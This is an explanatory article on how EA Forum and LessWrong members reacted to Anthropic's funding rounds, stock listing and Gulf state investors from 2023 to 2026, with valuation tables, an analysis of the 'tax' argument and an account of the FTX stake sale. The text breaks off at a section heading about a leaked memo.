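# How the EA Forum and LessWrong reacted to Anthropic's rising valuation and Gulf state investors, 2024–2026

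## What are Anthropic and the two forums, and how did the company's valuation grow?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 and presented it as a lab that would put safety first. Much of its early money came from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Anthropic later raised billions from Amazon and Google, sold shares to state funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The EA Forum and LessWrong are the main discussion sites of effective altruists and the neighboring rationalist community, respectively. Their members had helped the company grow, and they argued over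 what it was becoming.

### The founding claim and the first backers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. His sister Daniela Amodei is the company's president. Their argument for starting another AI company was roughly that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not cautious people take part, and that making it safe requires research on the most capable models, which only a company at the front of the field has. They also argued that a careful company that succeeds commercially can push its rivals to copy its precautions, a hope that supporters call a "race to the top". Critics answered that a new competitor speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

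Acting on this argument takes a lot of money, because a laboratory stays at the front only by training ever larger models, and each generation has cost far more than the last. Fundraising was therefore part of the safety plan from the start. That makes the later quarrel hard to settle, because a company would raise enormous sums whether it was faithfully following the plan or had forgotten it and simply wanted to grow.

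The founders wrote their purpose into the company's legal form by making Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors must balance this purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the filing's description does not rank the three. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

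Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has since funded a good deal of research on catastrophic risks. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest grantmaker close to effective altruism. A year later, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the movement's most visible donor, led a $580 million round. Most of the money came from FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Its bankruptcy administrators later sold the Anthropic stake.

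### The forums and their stake in the company

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site for essays on human reasoning, and for years he was its best-known writer. His worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity became one of the site's main subjects. The EA Forum covers the wider concerns of effective altruism, including global health, animal welfare and career choice, and much of it is also about AI. The two sites run on the same software, and many people write on both, often posting the same essay to each.

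Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score is called karma. Votes from users with a long record of well-received writing count for more than votes from newcomers. On comments, readers can also vote separately on whether they agree. High karma therefore means that active, established users thought a text worth reading. It is a poor guide to how many people share the author's view, and the voters are a self-selected group.

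Many users of the two forums felt that Anthropic was partly their business because donors from the effective altruism movement had funded its start. The movement also had personal ties to the company. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, recommended that engineers apply there. Anthropic employees post on both forums, often under their own names. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined the company's staff in 2025. People who had sent friends to work at Anthropic, or defended it to skeptics, had reason to ask whether the company had changed since then.

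Some members also had a financial interest in the company. Employees who sympathize with effective altruism own shares, and the founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. A rising share price could therefore eventually fund causes that forum members care about, and some members' salaries. This made both praise and criticism of the company awkward, though it does not make anyone's argument wrong.

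### From Amazon's first commitment to the stock market

Amazon made the first of the very large commitments in September 2023, when it promised up to $4 billion. Google followed within weeks. Neither deal came with a public valuation, partly because of how the deals were structured. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon's stake came partly from convertible notes that turned into shares only when the company went public. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later exchange for stock, and it can let the two sides delay setting a share price.

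Valuations are available for the rounds from March 2025 onward. That month Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic announced $13 billion at $183 billion, the first round to value the company above $100 billion. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at $380 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. On 28 May 2026 it announced $65 billion at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). All four valuations are post-money, meaning they include the money raised in the round.

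| Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Notable investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion, paid in full by March 2024 | Not disclosed | Amazon |
| October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | Not disclosed | Google |
| November 2024 | $4 billion | Not disclosed | Amazon |
| January 2025 | About $1 billion (press reports) | Not disclosed | Google |
| March 2025 (Series E) | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
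| September 2025 (Series F) | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed, Qatar Investment Authority |
| November 2025 | Up to $15 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia (up to $10 billion), Microsoft (up to $5 billion) |
| February 2026 (Series G) | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC of Singapore, Coatue, MGX of Abu Dhabi, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia, MGX, Amazon |
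| November 2026 (listing) | $93.5 billion from the public offering, $26.0 billion from a private sale | About $1.5 trillion (press estimate) | Public investors; Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC |

Adding these amounts together would overstate the total, because some of the money appears twice. For instance, the May 2026 figure of $65 billion includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon.

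In that round, the buyers and the company agreed that Anthropic was worth $900 billion before the deal. The buyers put in $65 billion, which brought the post-money valuation (the value including the new money) to $965 billion, and they received 65/965 of the shares, or about 6.7%. Existing shareholders together held the other 93.3%, so an investor with 10% before the round had about 9.3% after it. A $1 billion investment bought roughly 0.1%.

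The 6.7% went to all the buyers together, and Anthropic named more than thirty of them. Excluding the $15 billion from the cloud companies leaves about 5.2% for everyone else. Anthropic did not publish what each fund paid, but MGX, an AI investment company controlled by the government of Abu Dhabi, shared that 5.2% with some thirty other buyers. The 5.2% is an upper limit on what MGX bought in this round, but not on its total stake, since it had also bought in February. For comparison, Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock after the listing and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner, who cites the final prospectus.

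A valuation is calculated by applying the price a few buyers paid for a small portion of a company's shares to all of them, so it doesn't measure how much cash the company has. Anthropic's valuation rose to almost sixteen times its March 2025 level by May 2026, and sales growth explains much of the increase. The Decoder reported annualized revenue of $14 billion at the time of the February round, and by May, Anthropic put its own figure at more than $47 billion. (Annualized, or "run-rate", revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year.) The valuation therefore fell from about 27 times annualized revenue in February to about 21 times in May, a crude measure by which the company had become less expensive. Investors were still betting heavily on further growth both times.

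Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day under the symbol ANT. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies bought another 313 million shares, without ordinary voting rights, at the same price in a private sale worth about $26.0 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a figure of $81.3 billion, which leaves out the private sale and 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Even that smaller sum beat the previous record, the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

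Some of the money in the private sale had already been promised. Zinner explains that Google's purchase of about $10 billion used up half of the $20 billion in further financing it had already offered conditionally, and that the $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD also counted against an earlier promise. Anthropic got the cash sooner and without those conditions, but gave up an equal amount of later financing.

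The $1.5 trillion figure needs more care than the others in the table because Anthropic's announcements of the listing give a share price and the number of shares sold, but no valuation. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) credits the figure to the news site Axios and describes it as "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that people have a right to receive but do not yet hold. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, also treats it as a press calculation and warns that it depends on which shares are counted. At $83 a share, $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, of which the public offering and the private sale together made up about 8%.

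### Why the company needs so much money

Most of the money goes to compute, meaning the specialized chips used to train AI models and answer customers' requests, and the buildings and electricity needed to run them. In the weeks before the May 2026 round, Anthropic signed for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data centers on this scale take years to build, so Anthropic orders capacity well in advance and has to commit to paying for it before knowing how much its customers will want.

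Those promises add up to roughly $900 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose essays also appear on LessWrong, put the total at about $800 billion after reading the first version of the company's filing (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). An amendment of 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030. The other half is due over the following fifteen years.

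Anthropic took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters like that would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the coming year's commitments alone, before paying any salaries. The company is in no danger of missing next year's payments, though. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, out of $141 billion raised, and Zinner gives Anthropic's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from the share sales after costs. Together that is close to $250 billion, which is three and a half times what falls due in the first year but only a little over half of what falls due by 2030. The rest has to come from sales or from new investors and lenders.

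Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will need even more computing power than it has ordered. He reads the filing to mean that the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, this plan will keep Anthropic in need of capital even after it has paid for its present contracts.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for the compute it has committed to while its customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would sharply reduce its margins. Anthropic could shed some of these commitments in a bad year. Of the $895.4 billion it had disclosed by early November, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).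 The remaining $680 billion or so was not.

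## How did forum members react to the money from Amazon and Google?

When Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, members of each forum started a thread about it. Commenters took many of the positions that members repeated later, when the sums were far larger.

### The EA Forum and the idea of a tax

In the EA Forum thread *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*, NickLaing wrote that the news moved him further towards seeing the creation of Anthropic as "a net negative to the world". He argued that Amazon, a company driven almost entirely by profit, would keep pushing for more while paying less and less attention to safety. He was surprised that Anthropic would let this happen. Later in the thread, he conceded that he was no AI expert and that this was a hot take.

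Another commenter disagreed, arguing that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into an AI company with no interest in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. Anthropic, the commenter wrote, was in effect "levying a tax" on commercial interest in AI and spending the proceeds on alignment. The commenter put the tax rate at 50%, as a rough order-of-magnitude guess. On this view, Amazon's money was better for Anthropic to take than donors' money because Amazon would never have given it to charity. To justify taking donors' money, Anthropic would have had to do more good with it than the best alternative cause could.

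One reply was that without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have had no other company to fund, or at least none that could compete with OpenAI, because few people had the founders' experience of building OpenAI's early GPT models. Somebody asked why another company could not hire such people away from the leading labs. Somebody else named two candidates, Elon Musk's xAI and the chatbot startup Inflection, but added that both had arguably got started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Another reply was that ChatGPT's success would have been enough to get them started.

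The commenter who made that last point also noticed that people were answering different questions. Some were imagining that nobody had founded Anthropic, and others that Anthropic existed but had turned Amazon down. The tax argument is much stronger in the second case. By September 2023 the founders had left OpenAI long before, several other startups wanted capital, and Amazon needed a partner, so a refusal might well have sent the money to a less careful company. That possibility does little to show that founding Anthropic was a good idea.

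One critic rejected the premise both sides shared, that Anthropic would do good if investors left it alone. The critic wrote that the company did some alignment research but was also making AI more capable, and was gambling with hundreds of millions of lives without any democratic mandate. If that is right, a larger Anthropic does more harm regardless of who funds it.

The commenter who had proposed the tax had a "vague impression" that outside investors rarely gain control of a private company by accident, and asked for evidence either way. Others in the thread were somewhat reassured by Amazon's minority stake and apparent lack of a board seat. A skeptic brought up Microsoft, which also held a minority stake in OpenAI and had then rushed out a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. That example shows that an investor can use a lab's technology to rush out its own products, but not that Microsoft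 made OpenAI do anything.

Some members were more interested in the share price. One asked whether FTX's stake in Anthropic could now repay the exchange's customers. A commenter replied that $4 billion for less than half of the company implied a value of at least $8 billion, up from a reported $4.6 billion in June, which might roughly double the value of FTX's $500 million stake. FTX's shortfall was about $2 billion. The commenter then became less confident, rightly, because Amazon had paid only part of the $4 billion and its convertible notes did not set a share price.

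Members also argued about who was qualified to have an opinion. A defender of Anthropic accused the critics of incompetence and narrow-mindedness, and cited Dustin Moskovitz's support for the company as a reason to judge it less harshly. Moskovitz was not a neutral authority, because he had invested in Anthropic. Another member replied that such comments scare people away from a subject where it is already hard to disagree with famous people, and the defender accepted the point. One of the harshest critics complained of having −6 karma while a milder comment with much the same message had +36. People were probably voting on tone as well as on the deal.

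### LessWrong and the question of leverage

The LessWrong discussion, *Amazon to invest $4 billion in Anthropic*, was mostly about Amazon's power over Anthropic. One commenter wanted Anthropic's leaders to explain how the deal fitted with their promise to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust make decisions. The commenter wrote that Amazon might formally be just another minority investor, but it was a trillion-dollar company making Anthropic central to its AI strategy. It could also make life difficult for Anthropic through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that would supply much of Anthropic's computing. In the commenter's view, this put more pressure on Anthropic to commercialize aggressively.

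Someone replied with Anthropic's statement that its governance had not changed. The first commenter had already read it and was still worried about informal pressure. In a further reply, someone asked what Anthropic could possibly say to help. If the legal structure was the same and only the unspoken balance of power had shifted, an assurance that the company handled such things well would carry no information, because a company that handled them badly would say the same.

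This led to the most practical advice in either thread. A commenter recommended ignoring pleasant public relations, which any company can easily produce, and judging by past actions and hard commitments, which require a company to give something up. The commenter suggested asking what you would think of a lab if you knew only that it had taken $4 billion from Amazon, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust and adopted the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's own rules on which safeguards must be in place as its models grow more capable), and then judging OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same way. The advice is sound, but the policy is a weaker commitment than the trust, because Anthropic can rewrite the policy, while the trust has the power to elect directors.

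The other answer to the worry about leverage was that Google already owned a large share of Anthropic. If either Amazon or Google became demanding, Anthropic could turn to the other, so each had less influence over it.

Recent history supported this. Earlier in 2023, Google had paid $300 million for a reported 10% stake in Anthropic and become its "preferred cloud provider" (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*). Within months Amazon had become the "primary" one, and a few weeks later Google invested again. The same thing happened in April 2026, when Google made a new commitment days after Amazon did. Anthropic has never had to depend on only one of them for long, and after the listing the two companies held stakes of similar size.

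But having two backers helps Anthropic only where they want different things. If Amazon demanded a special favor, Anthropic could turn to Google instead. If both want Anthropic to sell more AI and buy more computing power, it can't use one to resist the other. This shared interest was the commercial pressure the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

Switching has also become harder. In November 2024 Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner and cloud provider, and described writing low-level code for Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers would have to redo this kind of work for Google's chips. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) partly shares the commenter's concern. It says that relying on partners who are also competitors may become a problem for Anthropic and force it to spend more on its own computing.

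When Amazon made its second $4 billion investment in Anthropic, in November 2024, Peers, a columnist at the technology news site The Information, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have become Amazon's main bet on AI, much as OpenAI was Microsoft's. An investor in that position can't easily threaten to walk away. But by early 2026, The Information reported, Amazon had committed $50 billion to OpenAI. Amazon now has an alternative to Anthropic, though Anthropic can still play Amazon and Google off against each other.

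### Little reaction to the later money

Amazon and Google kept investing after 2023, but forum members said little about it. Searches found two threads about the first $4 billion but none on either site about Amazon's investments of March 2024 or November 2024, Google's of January 2025, or the commitments both companies made in April 2026. The searches were not exhaustive and may have missed threads with unhelpful titles or comments under posts about other subjects.

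The forums were silent about Amazon's payment in March 2024 because it was the remaining $2.75 billion of a sum Amazon had already promised. Peers joked in *What Amazon’s Anthropic Update Doesn’t Tell Us* that the payment got attention only because there was so little other technology news that day.

When EA Forum members discussed Anthropic that month, they focused on its new model. In *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a commenter partly defended the company's public positions by noting that loudly advocating a pause in AI development would be a poor way to attract investors. The commenter added that Anthropic was still forming its views, with more information and talent than most. Another member replied that people at Anthropic had a large conflict of interest in forming those views. The investor argument also has a drawback as a defense, because if the need for investors discourages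 a company from calling for a pause, its silence is weak evidence of whether its staff think a pause would be wise.

However, Amazon's investment in November 2024 was entirely new money, and so was Google's in January 2025. The Financial Times reported Google's investment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly invests $1B+ in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2025).

The closest thing to a reaction in January was a short EA Forum post about Anthropic's value. The user akash shared a Forbes article of 8 January, which estimated that a $60 billion valuation would make all seven founders billionaires, and wrote that this would be welcome news if they gave effectively. akash listed Dario Amodei as the 43rd person to take the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income, and found names matching two other founders among the signatories. The post did not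 mention Google, whose investment was reported two weeks after the Forbes article came out.

Forum members' response to the April 2026 investments is harder to explain. Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, and days later Google committed $10 billion with up to $30 billion to follow, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). Together these came to as much as $65 billion, more than sixteen times the sum that started the argument in 2023.

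The later installments also came with conditions. Amazon's depended on commercial milestones, Ars Technica reported in *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon*, and Google's depended on performance targets, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026) in *26 April 2026*. In 2023 the LessWrong commenter could only suspect pressure to commercialize, and the same thread recommended looking for concrete evidence. By 2026 there was evidence of that kind, because Anthropic stood to receive billions for meeting targets, at least some of them commercial.

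Amazon and Google had probably stopped being news. They had been shareholders for three years, and anyone who objected to them on principle had likely said so already. Members were still interested in Anthropic itself. On the EA Forum, Joe Carlsmith's essay about leaving Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic drew 14 comments in November 2025, and a post about the Pentagon declaring the company a supply-chain risk drew 23 in February 2026.

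### Does the tax argument succeed?

The argument depends on where the money would otherwise have gone, how much of it Anthropic spends on safety, and how its growth affects other companies.

The first two can be combined in a calculation. Suppose Anthropic spends a share *s* of an investment on safety and the rest on building and selling more capable models. Suppose a share *c* of the money would otherwise have gone to a developer that spends nothing on safety. Each dollar invested then adds *s* dollars to safety spending and changes capabilities spending by (1 − *s*) − *c* dollars, so capabilities spending falls only if *c* is greater than 1 − *s*. The table shows the results for $4 billion, using made-up values of *s* and *c*.

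| Share spent on safety (*s*) | Share that would have gone to another developer (*c*) | Change in safety spending | Change in capabilities spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | +$2.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 50% | 25% | +$2.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| 10% | 100% | +$0.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 10% | 70% | +$0.4 billion | +$0.8 billion |

So the guess of 50% matters a great deal. At that rate, Anthropic would be drawing money away from capabilities if more than half of the investment would otherwise have gone to another developer. At 10%, that share would have to be more than nine tenths.

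There is decent evidence that Amazon would have spent heavily on AI without Anthropic. *Amazon’s big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023) describes AWS as "scrambling to stay relevant" after ChatGPT appeared. But Amazon might have spent the money on its own models, with less success. Its later commitment to OpenAI shows that it is willing to fund a lab that many forum members consider less careful, but also that investing in Anthropic did not stop it from funding other labs. If Amazon would have made the OpenAI deal either way, its investment in Anthropic was largely in addition to its funding for other labs, and *c* is low.

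There seems to be no public figure for the share spent on safety, but 50% looks much too high for the recent deals. Ars Technica reported that Anthropic would use Amazon's $5 billion to buy Amazon chips, and Evans describes the company as in effect "buying compute with equity". To count half of that computing power as safety spending, one would have to include much of the training of new models, on the founders' reasoning that safety research depends on it. But the same money would then also fund the AI race, so supporters of the tax argument could no longer say it had been taken away from capabilities.

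Even a low rate can fund a lot of research, since five percent of the $13 billion Amazon had put in by April 2026 would be $650 million. Someone who thinks alignment research is badly short of money, and that other companies will build powerful AI anyway, could reasonably accept more capabilities spending in return. They might also think a dollar spent on capabilities is less dangerous at Anthropic than elsewhere. That view depends on Anthropic's character, though, and NickLaing complained that Amazon's money would change it.

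The calculation also leaves out how rivals respond. In early April 2026 OpenAI boasted in a letter to shareholders that it had far more computing power than Anthropic and expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Axios. OpenAI evidently sees Anthropic as a competitor to outbuild. It would probably be building quickly anyway, because it also competes with Google and others. But if Anthropic's growth makes its rivals spend even slightly more, this could cancel out the benefit, because their budgets are so large. An extra 1% on $100 billion of spending by competitors is $1 billion, more than the $650 million of safety research in the example above.

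## What had Anthropic said and done about Gulf money before July 2025?

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a Slack message (the memo) that soon leaked, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. A fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, had already bought Anthropic shares more than a year earlier, in a sale Anthropic had a say in, though some journalists called the 2025 plan a reversal.

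### The sale of FTX's shares

FTX paid $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic, and later funding rounds diluted the stake to 7.84%, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*. In February 2024 the bankrupt exchange's administrators asked a Delaware court to let them sell the shares at auction or privately, as The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* reported. The stake was worth around $1.4 billion at Anthropic's latest reported valuation of about $18 billion. Some customers objected that FTX had bought the shares with money embezzled from them. Judge John Dorsey approved the plan on 22 February, after the order was changed to protect creditors' rights, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

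A month later, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said that Anthropic executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* (2024). Dario and Daniela Amodei took no part in the talks with investors but had the right to challenge a buyer, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*, which also summarized the CNBC report. They had told the bankers that they would not object to other sovereign wealth funds (investment funds owned by states), including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, which was already looking at the shares.

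The contract with the buyers is dated 22 March, the same day as the CNBC report. The FTX estate filed it in court as Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024). Clifton Bay was the FTX affiliate that held the shares. The largest of the 24 buyers was ATIC Third International Investment Company, identified in the contract as part of Mubadala. ATIC agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares at $30.0045 each, or about $500 million. That was 57% of the sale, which totaled 29.5 million shares and $884.1 million. The trading firm Jane Street was the second-largest buyer, at $100 million. The Ford Foundation was among the smaller buyers, at $5 million.

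These shares were about two thirds of FTX's holding, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC's purchase was therefore roughly 3% of Anthropic at the time. It paid as much for three eighths of FTX's shares as FTX had paid for all of them. The money went to the FTX estate, which was the seller, and not to Anthropic.

### Could Anthropic have stopped Abu Dhabi from buying?

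The sale probably needed Anthropic's agreement, though the contract leaves some doubt. The contract refers to Anthropic's consent to the transfer and to the buyers becoming shareholders, wherever Anthropic's existing agreements with its investors required that consent. Before the sale could close, each buyer also had to deliver a set of transfer documents, including an agreement with Anthropic.

Bankruptcy sales normally free an asset from other people's claims on it. This contract made an exception for any transfer limits in Anthropic's investor agreements, so the company kept whatever power those agreements gave it. One was a right of first refusal agreement, which usually lets a company or its existing investors buy shares that are for sale by matching an outsider's offer. Matching ATIC's offer could have cost $500 million, so refusing consent would have been a much cheaper way to keep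 Abu Dhabi out.

The contract does not set out the grounds on which Anthropic could refuse. A court might also have disliked a refusal that cost FTX's customers money. But the bankers apparently dropped Saudi buyers because Anthropic wanted them to, which suggests its objections influenced the sale in practice. If CNBC's sources were right, the founders knew Mubadala was interested and chose not to object.

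Anthropic does not seem to have explained publicly why it treated the two countries differently. One possible reason is concern about China. In March 2024, Nover's *Oil money meets AI* quoted Alexa Parks, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, on the pressure on Gulf states to choose between American and Chinese technology. G42, a large technology company in the UAE, had recently cut its ties with China, but Parks had not yet seen any Saudi firm forced to make that choice. If Anthropic's executives worried that a shareholder might pass information to the Chinese government, Emirati investors could have looked less risky than Saudi ones. This is a guess, and G42's earlier ties with China could equally have made Anthropic wary of Emirati investors.

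The reason can't have been a general rule against undemocratic governments. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both monarchies whose people cannot vote their rulers out, so a company with that rule would have had to object to Mubadala too.

### What Amodei wrote about democracies

In October 2024, seven months after the FTX sale, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about what might go right if AI becomes very powerful. He is less hopeful about peace and government than about medicine, poverty and work, which take up most of the essay. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, because it can also improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He concludes that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

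To achieve this, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would try to gain a lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, building quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior. It would also offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He hopes even the coalition's opponents would eventually find it better to accept this offer than to compete.

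One early objection was that the strategy was too aggressive. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark noted that other people privately called the same idea "hegemony" or "crush China", and argued that it was against America's security interests. Tegmark mainly worried that nobody yet knew how to control such systems, so a race to build them first could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. The essay's only comment on the EA Forum pointed out who had written it.

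Anthropic took up the same theme as a company in February 2025, after a summit of governments and AI companies in France. Its *Paris AI Summit* statement listed three subjects that deserved more attention at the next summit, and the first was the need for democracies to keep their lead in AI.

Neither text mentions who may own shares in an AI company. The entente strategy is about control of the technology, and owning 3% of the shares does not give a fund any chips or a copy of a model. Someone could agree with the whole essay and consistently accept a passive investor from Abu Dhabi.

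Still, critics can point to a tension between Gulf investment and the essay's aim, though not to a broken promise. Under Amodei's plan, countries outside the coalition receive the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting democracy. A Gulf monarchy that buys shares in a leading AI company receives some of those benefits as profits, without promising to support democracy.

### Chips and data centers

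Anthropic was much more specific about chips. American companies design most of the best AI chips. A government can count chips and require a license to export them, which is much harder with software or ideas. In January 2025 Amodei argued in another essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had made controls on chip sales to China more important.

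The same month, the Biden administration issued a rule, usually called the Diffusion Rule, that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy American AI chips fairly freely, and China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Most countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, were in the middle group, and the rule capped how many chips they could import without special arrangements. One reason for the caps was that chips sold to a third country might end up in China.

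Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, it proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. In April, Anthropic also asked for a lower limit on the small orders that buyers in the middle group could place without a license. The limit was then about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips.

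These proposals would have made large data centers in the Gulf harder to build but would not have banned them. In its April statement, Anthropic suggested letting countries in the middle group have more chips if their data centers were secure and their governments signed an agreement. Amodei used stronger language in the memo, where he wrote of the company's opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East as if his staff already knew of it. The company's private position may therefore have been firmer than its published one.

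The Trump administration instead announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the Diffusion Rule, as the president was visiting Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other technology executives joined him for parts of the trip. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and a week later OpenAI said it would help build the first gigawatt.

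The campus was far larger than anything in Anthropic's proposals. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 50,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. The campus's five gigawatts is about 70 times that.

Nobody from Anthropic was among the executives on the tour. This fits with the company's views on Gulf data centers, but it is weak evidence of its views on Gulf money, because Anthropic may not have been invited or may have had no deal to sign. By then, the company was also on poor terms with parts of the administration, partly because of its views on chip exports and AI regulation.

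Anthropic's position on chips also suited its business. Controls on exports to China hold back Chinese competitors, and limits on Gulf data centers would mostly have held back OpenAI, which had a project there when Anthropic had none. But the position also put Anthropic in open disagreement with Nvidia and the White House. Amodei had been making the argument since before OpenAI announced its Gulf project, so there is no good reason to think he invented it to hurt a rival.

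### Which refusals were real?

Critics of the memo often conflate three commitments: refusing Saudi money, refusing all Gulf money, and opposing large data centers in the Gulf.

Anthropic refused Saudi money, according to CNBC's sources, but it made that decision privately and about one sale. There is no sign that it ever published a general policy. The memo did not reverse the decision, since Amodei was proposing to approach the UAE and Qatar.

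There seems to be no record of Anthropic promising to refuse all Gulf money, and the Mubadala purchase is good evidence that it had no such rule. The idea that it did may come partly from careless reporting. In March 2024 FinanceFeeds ran the headline *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale*, although the article named Mubadala as a potential buyer. Nover took the Saudi refusal as a sign that some American AI companies would be slow to accept any Gulf money. When the memo leaked, Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, wrote of the company's "past opposition to funding from authoritarian regimes" and called the plan an ethical reversal.

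Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) comes closer to the truth when it describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". That is a fair description of the company's own fundraising, because Mubadala had bought its shares from FTX rather than from Anthropic. People inside and outside the company may well have taken this habit for a principled refusal of Gulf money, especially after reading *Machines of Loving Grace*.

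Anthropic's best-documented commitment on the Gulf is its opposition to data centers there, which Amodei repeated in the memo. The best place to look for evidence that Anthropic broke its word on the Gulf is therefore where it later put its computing power.

The July 2025 plan was still a real change. In the FTX sale, Anthropic only had to let a state fund buy shares from someone else. It received no money from the sale and had no reason to please the buyer in the hope of future investment. Under the new plan, Anthropic would ask such funds for billions of dollars and might need to ask again.

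## What did the leaked memo argue, and does the argument hold?

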